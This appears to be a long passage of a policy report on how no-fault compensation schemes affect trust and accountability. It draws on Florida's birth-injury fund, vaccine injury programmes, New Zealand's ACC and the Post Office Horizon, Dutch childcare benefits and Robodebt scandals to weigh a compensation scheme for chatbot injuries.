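The most important gap is in the second row, where families who used a fund got answers less often than those who sued. The most likely cause is discovery, which a fund doesn't offer. Differences between the families who chose each route could explain part of the gap, but they probably aren't the main reason. Finding out what had happened was very or extremely important to 62% of the families who used a fund, somewhat less than the 77% of those who had sued.

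Among parents who claimed only from a fund, 85% still named someone as responsible for the injury. Parents whom the fund had paid rated it 3.74 out of 5 overall and between 3.25 and 3.77 for its speed, its communication and most other things, but only 1.40 for "treatment of those responsible". Parents whom the fund had turned down gave it a similar rating for this, 1.50.

Some parents were content with that trade. One who didn't blame the doctor said, "I just wanted some way to pay for what my child needed." But another parent had refused to use the fund because it would "make the doctors and the hospital not have to answer".

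Two obstetricians reviewed the medical records without knowing which families had sued. They judged the overall care poor in 37% of the fund cases, 58% of the lawsuits, and 8% of the births with bad outcomes where the family never made a claim. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the funds let some potentially negligent doctors escape accountability. This is better evidence on accountability than satisfaction scores because it doesn't depend on what the parents believed.

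Successful plaintiffs lost 48% of their compensation to legal costs, while families paid by a fund lost 1.5%. The 48% figure comes from just 20 families, but it is close to Ball's estimate that only half of tort money reaches victims. In Florida, the odds of being paid were similar either way. The fund paid 20 of the 50 families who tried it first, and 22 of the 51 who sued first got money from suing. Of the 29 who got nothing from suing, 20 then tried the fund, and it paid 13 of them. Ellen would have the same second chance under an AI scheme that still allowed lawsuits.

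The study is limited because it compares surveys taken six years apart and because the researchers reached fewer than half of the mothers they looked for in 1996. It also could not show how the funds would perform over time. In 2021, reporters at the *Miami Herald* and ProPublica found that Florida's fund had built up about $1.5 billion while families fought it over wheelchairs, therapy and nursing. Within months the legislature raised the payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000 and put parents on the fund's board. Most Floridians probably first heard of the fund through this scandal.

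### Road accidents in two Australian states

An Australian study seems to point the other way. For *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems*, Nieke Elbers and five colleagues surveyed 182 people by phone in 2014, one or two years after a crash. Of these, 98 had claimed in New South Wales, where they had to show that somebody else was at fault, and 84 had claimed in Victoria, where a state agency pays regardless of who caused the crash.

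In Victoria, 84% thought the process was fair, compared with 46% in New South Wales. The gap was even larger on whether the claims manager had been objective (93% against 42%). Victorians were also happier with the money they had received so far (74% against 46%). Most people in New South Wales had hired a lawyer, and 85% of those said the lawyer had made the process easier, so they weren't simply harder to please.

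The two schemes differ in much more than fault, however. In New South Wales, seven private insurers handled the claims, and each claimant had to deal with the other driver's insurer, which profited by paying less. Lost wages came as a lump sum at settlement, and even minor claims took about two years to settle on average. Victoria paid lost wages every fortnight. Insurers in New South Wales also sent 54% of claimants to a doctor the insurer chose, while Victoria's agency did this with 10%. A no-fault scheme that private insurers ran on a tight budget might score no better than New South Wales.

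Recruitment differed too. In New South Wales the researchers wrote to 501 people, got 25 volunteers and recruited the other 75 through reminder calls. In Victoria they wrote to 149 people already taking part in the agency's own survey, and 103 took part. Both samples left out people whose claims had failed.

Victoria's sample included 14 people who were entirely at fault for their own crash, and people in that position tend to be grateful for whatever they receive. But even if all 14 called the process fair, removing them would lower the share of Victorians in the sample who called it fair only from 84% to 81%.

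Hardly anyone in the New South Wales group had seen a judge, and only two had been in a formal dispute, so the study compares a no-fault agency with negotiating fault with an insurer. That is a fair comparison for this question, because most injury claims are mostly negotiation of this kind.

The Florida and Australian results don't really conflict, because the researchers asked about different things. The Australian questions covered forms, staff, speed and money, but not whether the other driver had been held accountable for the crash. Sloan and colleagues did ask about those responsible, and that question got the lowest score in their survey. *Traumatic injury and perceived injustice*, a study of injured people in an Australian no-fault state, found that whom they blamed was still linked to how unjust they felt their situation was. It surveyed people only once, so some may have looked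 for someone to blame because they were already suffering more.

The studies suggest that a well-run no-fault scheme can seem fairer than an insurance dispute and still leave claimants thinking that nobody answered for the injury. The best evidence on what people without a claim think comes from vaccine injury schemes and New Zealand.

### How the American vaccine programme works

Vaccines have saved millions of lives but in extremely rare cases cause injury, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026). The title refers to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which writers on AI liability often cite. Congress created it in 1986, after a surge of lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market.

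Suppose Tom's shoulder becomes stiff and painful the day after a flu shot.

1. Tom files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of his first symptom. The opposing party is the US health secretary. The manufacturer takes no part.
2. Doctors at the health department review his records, and Justice Department lawyers either concede the claim or contest it.
3. A special master, a lawyer whom the court's judges appoint to hear these cases, decides it without a jury. If the injury and its timing match an entry on an official table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Tom's does, because the table lists shoulder injuries that begin within 48 hours of a shot. For an unlisted injury he would have to prove the cause.
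4. If Tom wins, a trust fund pays his medical costs, his lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease it prevents. The programme usually pays Tom's lawyer too, even if he loses.
5. Tom can appeal. Once the judgment is final, he has 90 days to accept or reject it. He can sue the manufacturer only if he rejects it.

The Supreme Court removed most of the value of the right to reject a judgment in 2011. Hannah Bruesewitz had begun having seizures as a baby, after a vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. After a special master ruled against the family, her parents rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer version. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Court held by six votes to two that the 1986 law bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective.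 People can still sue over a contaminated batch or, within limits, over poor warnings.

If Congress copied this rule for chatbots, Ellen could turn down her $230,000 and go to court, but she could not argue that the company had designed its model badly, which would probably be her main argument.

COVID-19 vaccines came under a different and much stricter programme, which covers vaccines, drugs and devices for declared public health emergencies.

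| | Vaccine injury programme | Countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A special master attached to a court | Health department officials |
| Time limit | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyer | The programme usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Appeal | To a judge, then to higher courts | To a panel within the department |
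| Suing the manufacturer | After rejecting a judgment, but not over design | Only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury |
| Claims approved | Nearly half of about 25,000 decided since 1988 | 92, or about 3% of those decided by June 2024 |

The countermeasures programme had received about 13,000 claims by June 2024 and had decided only a quarter of them, according to Congress's auditors. Many claims failed because people missed the one-year limit or couldn't supply the records. The programme had paid about $6.5 million, mostly for claims about the 2009 swine flu vaccine. In 2023 a group of people who said COVID-19 vaccines had injured them sued the government, arguing that the programme denied them due process.

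Both programmes are no-fault schemes that protect manufacturers, but injured people experience them very differently. An AI scheme that used the second programme's rules would give Ellen no hearing, no judge and poor odds of compensation, and would be hard to defend.

### Did the shield cause the distrust?

The history of vaccines suggests that shielding manufacturers from lawsuits mostly gives an argument to people who distrust vaccines for other reasons. Critics often ask why manufacturers need this protection if their products are so safe. The question is effective, and opponents of an AI scheme could ask the same about chatbots.

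Distrust of vaccines predated the liability shield. In 1982 a television documentary claimed that the whooping cough vaccine caused brain damage, and lawsuits multiplied over the next few years. Congress passed the 1986 law in response, and a group of parents who believed vaccines had hurt their children helped shape it.

The timing of the later decline doesn't fit either. In Gallup's polls, 94% of Americans in 2001, when the shield was 15 years old, thought it extremely or very important for parents to have their children vaccinated. By 2024, 69% did. Much of the fall came after 2019 and was mainly among Republicans, whose share answering "extremely important" dropped from 52% to 26%. The share among Democrats barely changed. The shield covers everyone's vaccines equally, so it can't by itself explain why confidence fell mainly in one party.

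French patients can sue vaccine manufacturers, yet in a 2016 survey of 67 countries, France had the highest share of people who disagreed that vaccines are safe, at 41%.

None of this shows that the shield is harmless. The fall in trust after 2019 also coincided with new vaccines, a stronger shield and a programme that rejected almost everyone who applied, and some of the people it rejected had good reason to feel abandoned. A shield may also make distrust harder to reverse, because a company that never had to defend its product in court can't point to a verdict in its favour. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which is to tell a random half of a survey's respondents about the shield and compare how much the two halves trust vaccines.

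Payments can also increase suspicion. In about 60% of the awards in the main programme, the government settled without concluding that the vaccine caused the injury. Campaigners tend to count them all as proof of harm. In 2008 the government conceded that vaccines had aggravated a rare disorder in Hannah Poling, a girl who had symptoms of autism. Activists presented this as an official admission that vaccines cause autism. A year later, special masters rejected that claim after hearing weeks of expert evidence in test cases, but activists largely ignored their rulings. Tyler and Thorisdottir warned of a similar suspicion about the September 11 fund.

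The programme has since faced political opposition. In July 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called it broken and promised to fix it, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to let people sue manufacturers without going through it first. Aboulenein, in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*, describes Kennedy as a longtime anti-vaccine activist, and the plan his department announced on October 8, 2026, as the latest step in reshaping federal immunisation policy. The plan includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Gleeson (2026), in *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives*, reports that the measures concern reporting, tracking,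 research and treatment. They don't set new rules for who gets compensation.

Kennedy is formally the opposing party in every petition, and he can also propose changes to the table of recognised injuries. Adding injuries without good evidence would please some claimants, but it would drain the trust fund and officially endorse claims that scientists reject. Removing well-supported injuries would hurt people like Tom. An AI scheme would need a similar list, and a future official could change it for reasons largely unrelated to chatbots.

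### Trust in New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can give up injury lawsuits and keep the public's trust. In 1967 a royal commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse called the fault system a lottery and proposed covering everyone for accidents, whether or not they happened at work. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) now runs the scheme, which began in 1974. Injured people can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant, but only if the defendant meant to cause harm or knowingly ran the risk.

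In the first quarter of 2026, public trust and confidence in ACC was 62%, just over its target of 61%, according to ACC's *Quarter Three Performance Report* (2026). ACC calls the figure stable but warns that it could fall, because the volume and tone of negative feedback have worsened and ACC is turning down many claims. Reviews requested by claimants take an average of 121 days to resolve, almost 14 days longer than a year earlier.

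The long-run trend is impossible to trace because ACC has used three different surveys since 2015, as it explained in reply to an information request (ACC, 2026). The first produced a net score, and the second gave the percentage who trusted ACC among people who felt they knew enough about it. The current one uses a scale from 0 to 11 and counts 7 to 10 as high trust, so the 62% is presumably the share who chose those answers. ACC declined to release the questionnaire, citing its agreement with the polling company.

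Even so, 62% is respectable for an agency that refuses people money every day. It is hardly comparable with the 53% of Americans who expressed confidence in their state's courts in 2025, because the countries and the questions differ. The safest reading is that half a century without injury lawsuits has not destroyed public trust in the agency that replaced them.

Some of that trust probably comes from familiarity. ACC accepted more than 2.1 million new claims in 2024/25 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2025), in a country of about 5.3 million people. Nearly everyone has claimed for something or knows someone who has. An AI scheme would pay a few thousand people, and most of the public would know it only from the news. ACC also reports that 90.7% of its spending goes to clients or to services for them, higher than Ball's 85% for the vaccine programme.

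Trust in a scheme can also survive tighter limits on payments. Hartwich (2026) warns in *Half a turnaround*, a release from the New Zealand Initiative think tank, that ACC's recent financial recovery rests on tighter decisions and moving people off the scheme, not on proven rehabilitation. ACC's own report describes lower approval rates for elective surgery and stronger processes for suspending weekly payments. The trust figure has hardly moved, perhaps because only a minority of claimants have noticed the changes so far.

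A bigger limitation is that the survey is about ACC, which pays for injuries but doesn't usually cause them. Someone can trust ACC to pay for a broken leg and still think the builder who left the hole uncovered got away with it.

New Zealanders do care whether a case goes to trial. In 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men. Prosecutors charged the mining company's former chief executive with safety offences, then dropped the charges in 2013 after an offer to pay the families $3.41 million. Anna Osborne, who lost her husband, and Sonya Rockhouse, who lost her son, challenged the decision in court. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had acted unlawfully by agreeing to drop the case in return for the money. Almost everyone involved had grown up with no-fault compensation, but the two women still spent years objecting to a payment that replaced a trial.

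### A separate office for answers

In 1994, twenty years after its accident scheme began, New Zealand added a separate Health and Disability Commissioner to handle complaints and hold health providers to account, according to the medical news site MDedge. An inquiry in 1988 had found that a doctor at an Auckland hospital had left women with abnormal cervical cells without standard treatment. Patients can complain for free, without a lawyer. The commissioner can arrange for an advocate to help resolve the complaint, send it to mediation or investigate it. After an investigation, the commissioner gives an opinion on whether the provider breached a code of patients' rights, according to Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Healthcare in New Zealand*. Disciplinary proceedings against a doctor also start with a complaint to the commissioner.

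Because money and answers come from different offices, researchers can see which one people go to. Marie Bismark, who had been a legal adviser to the commissioner, and three colleagues studied injuries from public hospital admissions in 1998. They compared 582 people who had claimed compensation for an injury with 254 complaints about one, and read the complaint letters to find out what the writers wanted. In the 154 letters that were clear enough to classify:

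- 50% wanted something corrected so that other patients would not suffer the same harm.
- 40% wanted better communication, usually an explanation and sometimes an apology.
- 18% mentioned compensation, although the commissioner can't award it.
- 12% wanted the provider disciplined or punished.

A woman whose mother had died of undiagnosed liver cancer wrote, "If lessons can be learned that would be ..." according to Scoop's *Complaints inspired by concern for future patients*. Of the 48 complainants who had lost a friend or relative, 28 gave similar reasons for complaining and only four asked for sanctions.

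These letters are better evidence of what people want than interviews with plaintiffs, who may play down money. A complainant in New Zealand has nothing to gain financially and doesn't have to accuse anyone of negligence to be heard. The complainants' wishes are similar to those of the parents in Florida, one of whom sued to "prevent this from happening again". The main difference is the wish to punish. Among the Florida families who had sued, 76% said that making those responsible pay was very or extremely important to them. People who sue may already be angrier, or suing may make them angrier because a lawsuit has to accuse someone.

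Eligibility for money, as well as values, affected which of the two offices people chose. Deaths accounted for 33% of the complaints but 4% of the compensation claims. ACC pays little beyond funeral costs for a death unless the person had dependants, which left many bereaved families with little to claim. People of working age and those with permanent disabilities were more likely to seek compensation. A quarter of the complainants also claimed compensation, so they wanted both money and answers. The scheme was also less purely no-fault at the time than its reputation suggests. According to MDedge, it covered errors in which a provider had fallen below a reasonable standard of care, along with rare and severe results of proper treatment. In 2005, New Zealand removed the requirement to find an error.

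Payment alone gives patients none of the information these complainants asked for. An investigation can produce an explanation, a published opinion that a provider did wrong and recommendations for preventing a repeat. It can also alert the authorities to dangers. Bismark compared complainants with injured patients who had not complained, and concluded that complaints were "a valuable portal for observing serious threats to patient safety". However, patients have less control over a complaint to the commissioner than over a lawsuit, and the commissioner formally investigates only a small share of complaints. The letters also don't show how many people got what they hoped for.

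Neither office reaches most injured people. The researchers estimated that more than 50,000 patients suffered some harm from their care in New Zealand's public hospitals in 1998, and fewer than 800 of them appear in either set of records. Many of the injuries were too minor to qualify for compensation. But *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006), which matched claims against patients' medical records, found that only a small proportion of eligible patients received compensation and that vulnerable groups were the least likely to claim, according to Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation*. Some patients may not claim because they don't know they are eligible or would rather have an apology. Supporters of an AI scheme can fairly argue that few victims ever sue, but New Zealand's experience suggests that abolishing lawsuits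 doesn't lead the rest to claim compensation.

Ellen's case might not be covered by either office. New Zealand's accident law excludes most strokes unless treatment by a registered health professional caused them, and a chatbot isn't one. The company would also argue that the commissioner's code doesn't apply to it because it doesn't provide health care. Since the bar on lawsuits applies only to injuries the scheme covers, she could probably sue.

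## What happened when governments set up payment schemes for computer-system failures?

Three governments have had to compensate thousands of people who were harmed with the help of computer systems. British accounting software reported losses that had never happened, an Australian formula produced false debts, and a Dutch model helped officials choose which parents to investigate over childcare benefits. These cases are the closest precedents for a scheme that pays for AI harm, although none of the systems resembled a modern chatbot. People in all three countries could go to court throughout.

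### How sub-postmasters proved that the software was wrong

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, recorded their transactions in Horizon, which calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office demanded the difference. But bugs sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing.

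Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that this could happen, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost at once. The Post Office insisted for years that the data was accurate, and between 2000 and 2013 it used that data to prosecute sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people, and thousands more had to repay money they had never lost.

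At first the courts mostly helped the Post Office. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the evidence was in Fujitsu's records. Lee Castleton had no lawyer when he disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 in a civil court. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 towards the Post Office's costs, which bankrupted him.

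In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates and others formed a campaign group. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office opened a mediation scheme in 2013 to resolve the claims without a lawsuit, and about 150 people applied. Independent accountants investigated the cases and criticised the Post Office, which ended their contract in 2015 and kept denying that Horizon had any general fault. The scheme failed largely because the Post Office, which ran it, wouldn't accept that it might be wrong.

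About 555 sub-postmasters then sued as a group. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The judge, Peter Fraser, began with trials on questions all the claimants shared rather than on individual claims. In March 2019 he ruled largely in their favour on what their contracts meant, and the Post Office responded by asking him to step down for bias, without success. That December he ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

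The Post Office and the claimants had settled for £57.75 million five days before the ruling on the Horizon software. Lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant, a small part of what most had lost. The public still got the ruling because the trials were already over. If the Post Office had offered the same settlement in 2017 on confidential terms, it might have gone on defending Horizon for years.

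The rulings had consequences beyond the 555. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021. Fraser also sent prosecutors his concerns about the evidence given by Fujitsu employees, and the police opened an investigation.

### Four schemes and £1.7 billion

The settlement led to the first compensation scheme, for sub-postmasters who had not been part of the lawsuit. Others followed as it emerged that more groups had received too little or nothing. The figures are from the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

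| Scheme | Who could claim | Who ran it | Paid by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme (2020) | Sub-postmasters who had covered false shortfalls and had not sued | The Post Office | £1,026 million |
| Overturned Convictions (2021) | People whose convictions the courts had quashed | The Post Office, until it closed in June 2025 | £68 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme (2023) | The 492 people in the lawsuit who had no convictions | The business department | £235 million |
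| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme (2024) | People whose convictions Parliament had quashed, and later the unsettled court cases too | The business department | £319 million |

The department has also paid £17 million on appeals from the Shortfall Scheme. By late October 2026, the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had settled, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). Sub-postmasters who have not yet applied have until next summer.

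Lawyers have taken a much smaller share of the money from the schemes than from the lawsuit. According to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026), the government had spent £126.1 million on the legal costs of running the schemes by June 30. That is about 8% of what claimants had received by then. The figure excludes the fees the government pays to claimants' own lawyers, but legal costs took about 80% of the group settlement. The comparison favors the schemes, though, because the lawsuit had already paid for most of the work of proving that Horizon was faulty.

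Taxpayers have paid for almost all of this because the Post Office couldn't afford to. Fujitsu has agreed in principle to contribute, but the government told Parliament in October 2025 that it did not expect to settle the amount until Williams had finished the inquiry's report (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June 2026 that a parliamentary committee had urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately. The amount was still undecided in November, according to NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

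### What the sub-postmasters thought of the scheme

The Post Office ran the Shortfall Scheme with help from its own law firm. It designed the scheme so that people could claim without lawyers, and it didn't pay for legal help with preparing a claim. It expected a few hundred claims but had received 2,523 by November 2020, after extending the original August deadline. It couldn't afford to pay them, and nobody got an offer until the government agreed in March 2021 to provide the money.

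In the scheme's first four months, the Post Office published no proper guidance on claiming for consequential losses, such as the collapse of a business, so some claimants probably left them out. A panel of independent experts recommended a sum for each claim. The Post Office had to approve each sum, but it never offered less than the panel recommended.

Many applicants were dissatisfied with the scheme, even though supporters of an AI fund might see its acceptance rate as a success. By July 2024, about 84% of people who had received an offer had accepted it. That summer, the inquiry commissioned YouGov to survey applicants, and 1,483 of the 3,476 invited responded. YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024) reports that 49% were dissatisfied with the scheme and 12% were satisfied. Among those with a decision, 59% were dissatisfied with the amount, 52% with how long it took, and 49% with the lack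 of information about how the sum was determined. Williams notes that only 15% of those who had accepted an offer did so because they were satisfied with it.

Williams suggests that people also accept low offers because delay has worn them down or they urgently need the money. The 84% is therefore good evidence that people wanted their claims to be over, but not that they thought the offers were fair.

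The scheme handled small claims better than large ones. It offered exactly the amount claimed to 73% of applicants who asked for less than £20,000, compared with 26% of those who asked for more than £100,000. Some of the large claims may have been too high, but Williams accepted evidence from a Post Office director that the organisation had been unnecessarily adversarial over its first offers in difficult cases. Some offers rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant refused the first one.

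Among claimants who had received a decision, 77% of those who had taken legal advice were dissatisfied with the amount, compared with 56% of the others, according to additional YouGov figures published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). This may be because their lawyers told them what a court would award. But they also had larger claims on average, and larger claims were more likely to lead to a dispute, so the advice may not be the cause. If it is, a scheme that keeps lawyers out could get better ratings partly because its claimants don't know what they have given up.

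In 2024 the government began offering £75,000 to anyone with an eligible shortfall, without requiring them to prove how much they had lost. It also topped up the payments of about 1,800 people who had already settled for less. The number of claims rose from about 4,100 that July to 14,609 two years later. Williams thinks many of these people received more than they had lost, and fears that the cost will make officials less generous with the large claims that remain.

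The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes Williams's finding that a significant percentage of the sub-postmasters who had died since the inquiry began never received full redress.

Some applicants appreciated that the scheme amounted to the Post Office admitting fault and bringing the problem to light. That is a kind of accountability, but it resulted from the lawsuit. The Post Office had not admitted fault in its 2013 mediation scheme.

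### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials had no information about why an application had scored highly, and that for several years the model had treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk.

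Of the three systems, this one is the closest to AI, but its model only affected whom officials investigated. Much of the damage came from their later decisions. Suppose Samira received €12,000 in a year and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, she had to repay the whole €12,000. Officials also accused many parents of acting deliberately or with gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

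Many parents appealed to the courts, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed that parents with small errors could owe the full amount. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept this interpretation for too long.

Accountability came mostly from outside the courts. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had fought for families since 2014, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL investigated with help from two members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used data on people's nationality. But public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and the prime minister's party came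 first in the March 2021 general election.

By then the government had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. About 69,500 parents had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a government progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications site. A finance ministry unit called UHT decided which of them were victims. The ministry was also responsible for the tax authority, so the department at fault was judging the claims.

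UHT took much longer than it had expected. It finished assessing more than 69,000 applications only at the end of 2025, five years after the promise, according to a minister's letter published by the Dutch parliament. It has recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, so the basic payments alone come to at least €1.2 billion. The state has also cancelled debts and paid the parents' children.

Parents who lost more than €30,000 then face another assessment. In March 2026, ministers were still writing to parliament about how to compensate these parents, for example in a letter from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). The government's measures to reduce delays include an online portal, fixed time limits for practical help and offers of a negotiated settlement, according to the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

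There seems to be no survey of Dutch parents to compare with YouGov's. One part of the operation does address a complaint common in research on claimants, that nobody listens to them. A foundation that Princess Laurentien helped set up lets parents tell their whole story and uses it to propose a settlement. Even so, the foundation wrote to parliament arguing that a just recovery required five choices. The letter is listed in a record of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026).

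The minister's letter says the operation is meant to repair the relationship between the state and its victims. Among the wider public, the share of Dutch people who trusted the lower house fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter by 2023, according to Statistics Netherlands. Trust in 2020 was unusually high because people had rallied behind the government early in the pandemic. The country then went through lockdown disputes, the longest coalition talks in its history and a surge in energy prices. The scandal probably contributed to the fall, but these figures can't show how much, or whether the slow payments made it worse.

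### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by simple division. Suppose Priya earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost her job and correctly claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. Tax records showed that she had earned A$26,000 that year. The system divided this by 26 fortnights and concluded that she had earned A$1,000 in each, including those for which she had reported no earnings. The benefits agency then wrote to her, often years later, asking her to prove otherwise. If she couldn't find her old payslips, the agency treated her as owing the government money.

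In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals began ruling that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions and the government didn't appeal against them, so the government could keep sending the same letters to other people after losing a case. When Madeleine Masterton took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. It also cancelled Deanna Amato's debt, but she continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful.

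Meanwhile, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. The case settled in November 2020, just before the trial was due to begin. A judge approved the settlement in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This was on top of refunds of the money the government had wrongly collected. But the settlement meant that ministers and officials did not have to explain at a trial what they had known.

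A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later made them do so. It could compel people to testify and produce documents. In July 2023 it called the scheme "crude and cruel" and reported that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless the law was changed.

The new evidence made the settlement look far too small. Gordon Legal appealed against it in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the earlier compensation. The Federal Court set the original settlement aside because of what the commission had uncovered, according to its summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The amended claims included misfeasance in public office, which means officials knowingly abused their power or were recklessly indifferent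 to whether they had it.

The court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money and that the whole affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Payments will average A$3,800 each, though individual amounts will vary. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that the full settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Legal costs are therefore about 2% of the total, compared with 80% of the Horizon settlement, which suggests that they don't have to use up most of the money won in large group lawsuits.

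Robodebt never had a compensation scheme separate from the courts. Services Australia, the benefits agency behind the debts, sent the notices, but a judge had to approve the terms. People had to register by March 6, 2026, or get nothing, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Since the agency had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, many of them evidently didn't register.

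Little is known about how claimants rated the process, apart from what the people who led the lawsuit have said. One of them, Nathan Knox, said Australians should now know they can "demand respect and fairness, especially from their government", according to Neos Kosmos. Someone who fought the case for years and won is more likely to feel this way than someone who got a text message about registering.

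Individual officials have faced less accountability. The Mansfield Courier reported in 2025 that the National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, and that the government had yet to act on many of the royal commission's recommendations.

### Where the distrust came from

The original harm explains most of the distrust. YouGov also surveyed 1,015 current sub-postmasters in 2024, and 65% disagreed that the Post Office was trustworthy. In the same survey, 69% said they had experienced an unexplained discrepancy in Horizon since January 2020, after the court had ruled on the software. The response rate was only 16%, so the angriest sub-postmasters may be overrepresented. Still, such discrepancies could make sub-postmasters distrust the Post Office even if they had never had a bad experience with a compensation scheme. Dutch parents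 and Australian benefit claimants had also lost faith in the authorities well before anyone offered them compensation.

The courts were open in all three countries, but early on they often failed to fix the problem. English courts trusted the software, Dutch judges accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, and Australian tribunal members identified the flaw only in unpublished decisions. In each country, people who challenged the system on their own usually lost or won rulings that helped only them.

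But the courts still mattered. The British group lawsuit established that Horizon was faulty after the Post Office had denied it for nearly twenty years, and the Amato case ended the legal argument for Robodebt. If sub-postmasters had been unable to sue, the 2013 mediation scheme might have been all they ever got. Investigations outside the courts also helped establish the truth. In the Netherlands, journalists and parliament uncovered most of the facts, and in Australia the royal commission found what the first class action had missed.

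Having the body at fault run the scheme clearly made things worse, though it is hard to say by how much. Williams found that many people were very suspicious of everything the Post Office and the department did in running the schemes, because both were alleged to have caused the harm. The Post Office gave them good reason when it moved some employees from the teams that had investigated sub-postmasters to the unit that compensated them, which one of its directors called "an insult", according to BBC's *Post Office IT system still causing cash shortfalls*. Williams recommended a permanent public body, independent of whoever caused the harm, to run future schemes.

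However, low offers and long delays would have angered people whoever ran the schemes. The business department's scheme for the people who had sued was also slow. In early 2024 Alan Bates rejected its first offer, which he said was about a sixth of what he had claimed. By late 2024 no more than about a third of the claimants who wanted an individual assessment had accepted their first offer. The department is the Post Office's only shareholder, so its scheme doesn't clearly show how an independent operator would have performed. Hyde (2026) blames the adversarial process largely on the Post Office's own approach, and not only on its lawyers, in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*. An AI company that ran its own claims fund would have the same reasons as the Post Office to keep offers low.

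None of the payment schemes decided who was responsible, and in Britain that question is still unsettled. Williams can criticise people but has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability, and the police investigation was focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026, according to NewsNow. Payment and accountability have still affected each other. Williams mentions 13 people with quashed convictions who hadn't yet submitted a full claim because they had chosen to wait for the end of the inquiry or for its report. The September 11 families had to choose between the fund and a lawsuit before the commission on the attacks had reported, and Australians accepted A$112 million before they knew what government lawyers had said in 2014.

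These cases differ from AI injuries in ways that limit the comparison. The governments had accused innocent people of dishonesty, so many victims needed to clear their names, which a payment couldn't do. Ellen hasn't been accused of anything. The governments were also offering to put right harm they had caused themselves, whereas a state scheme for AI injuries would pay for harm caused by private companies. That could make people less suspicious of the scheme, unless they thought the companies had helped write its rules.

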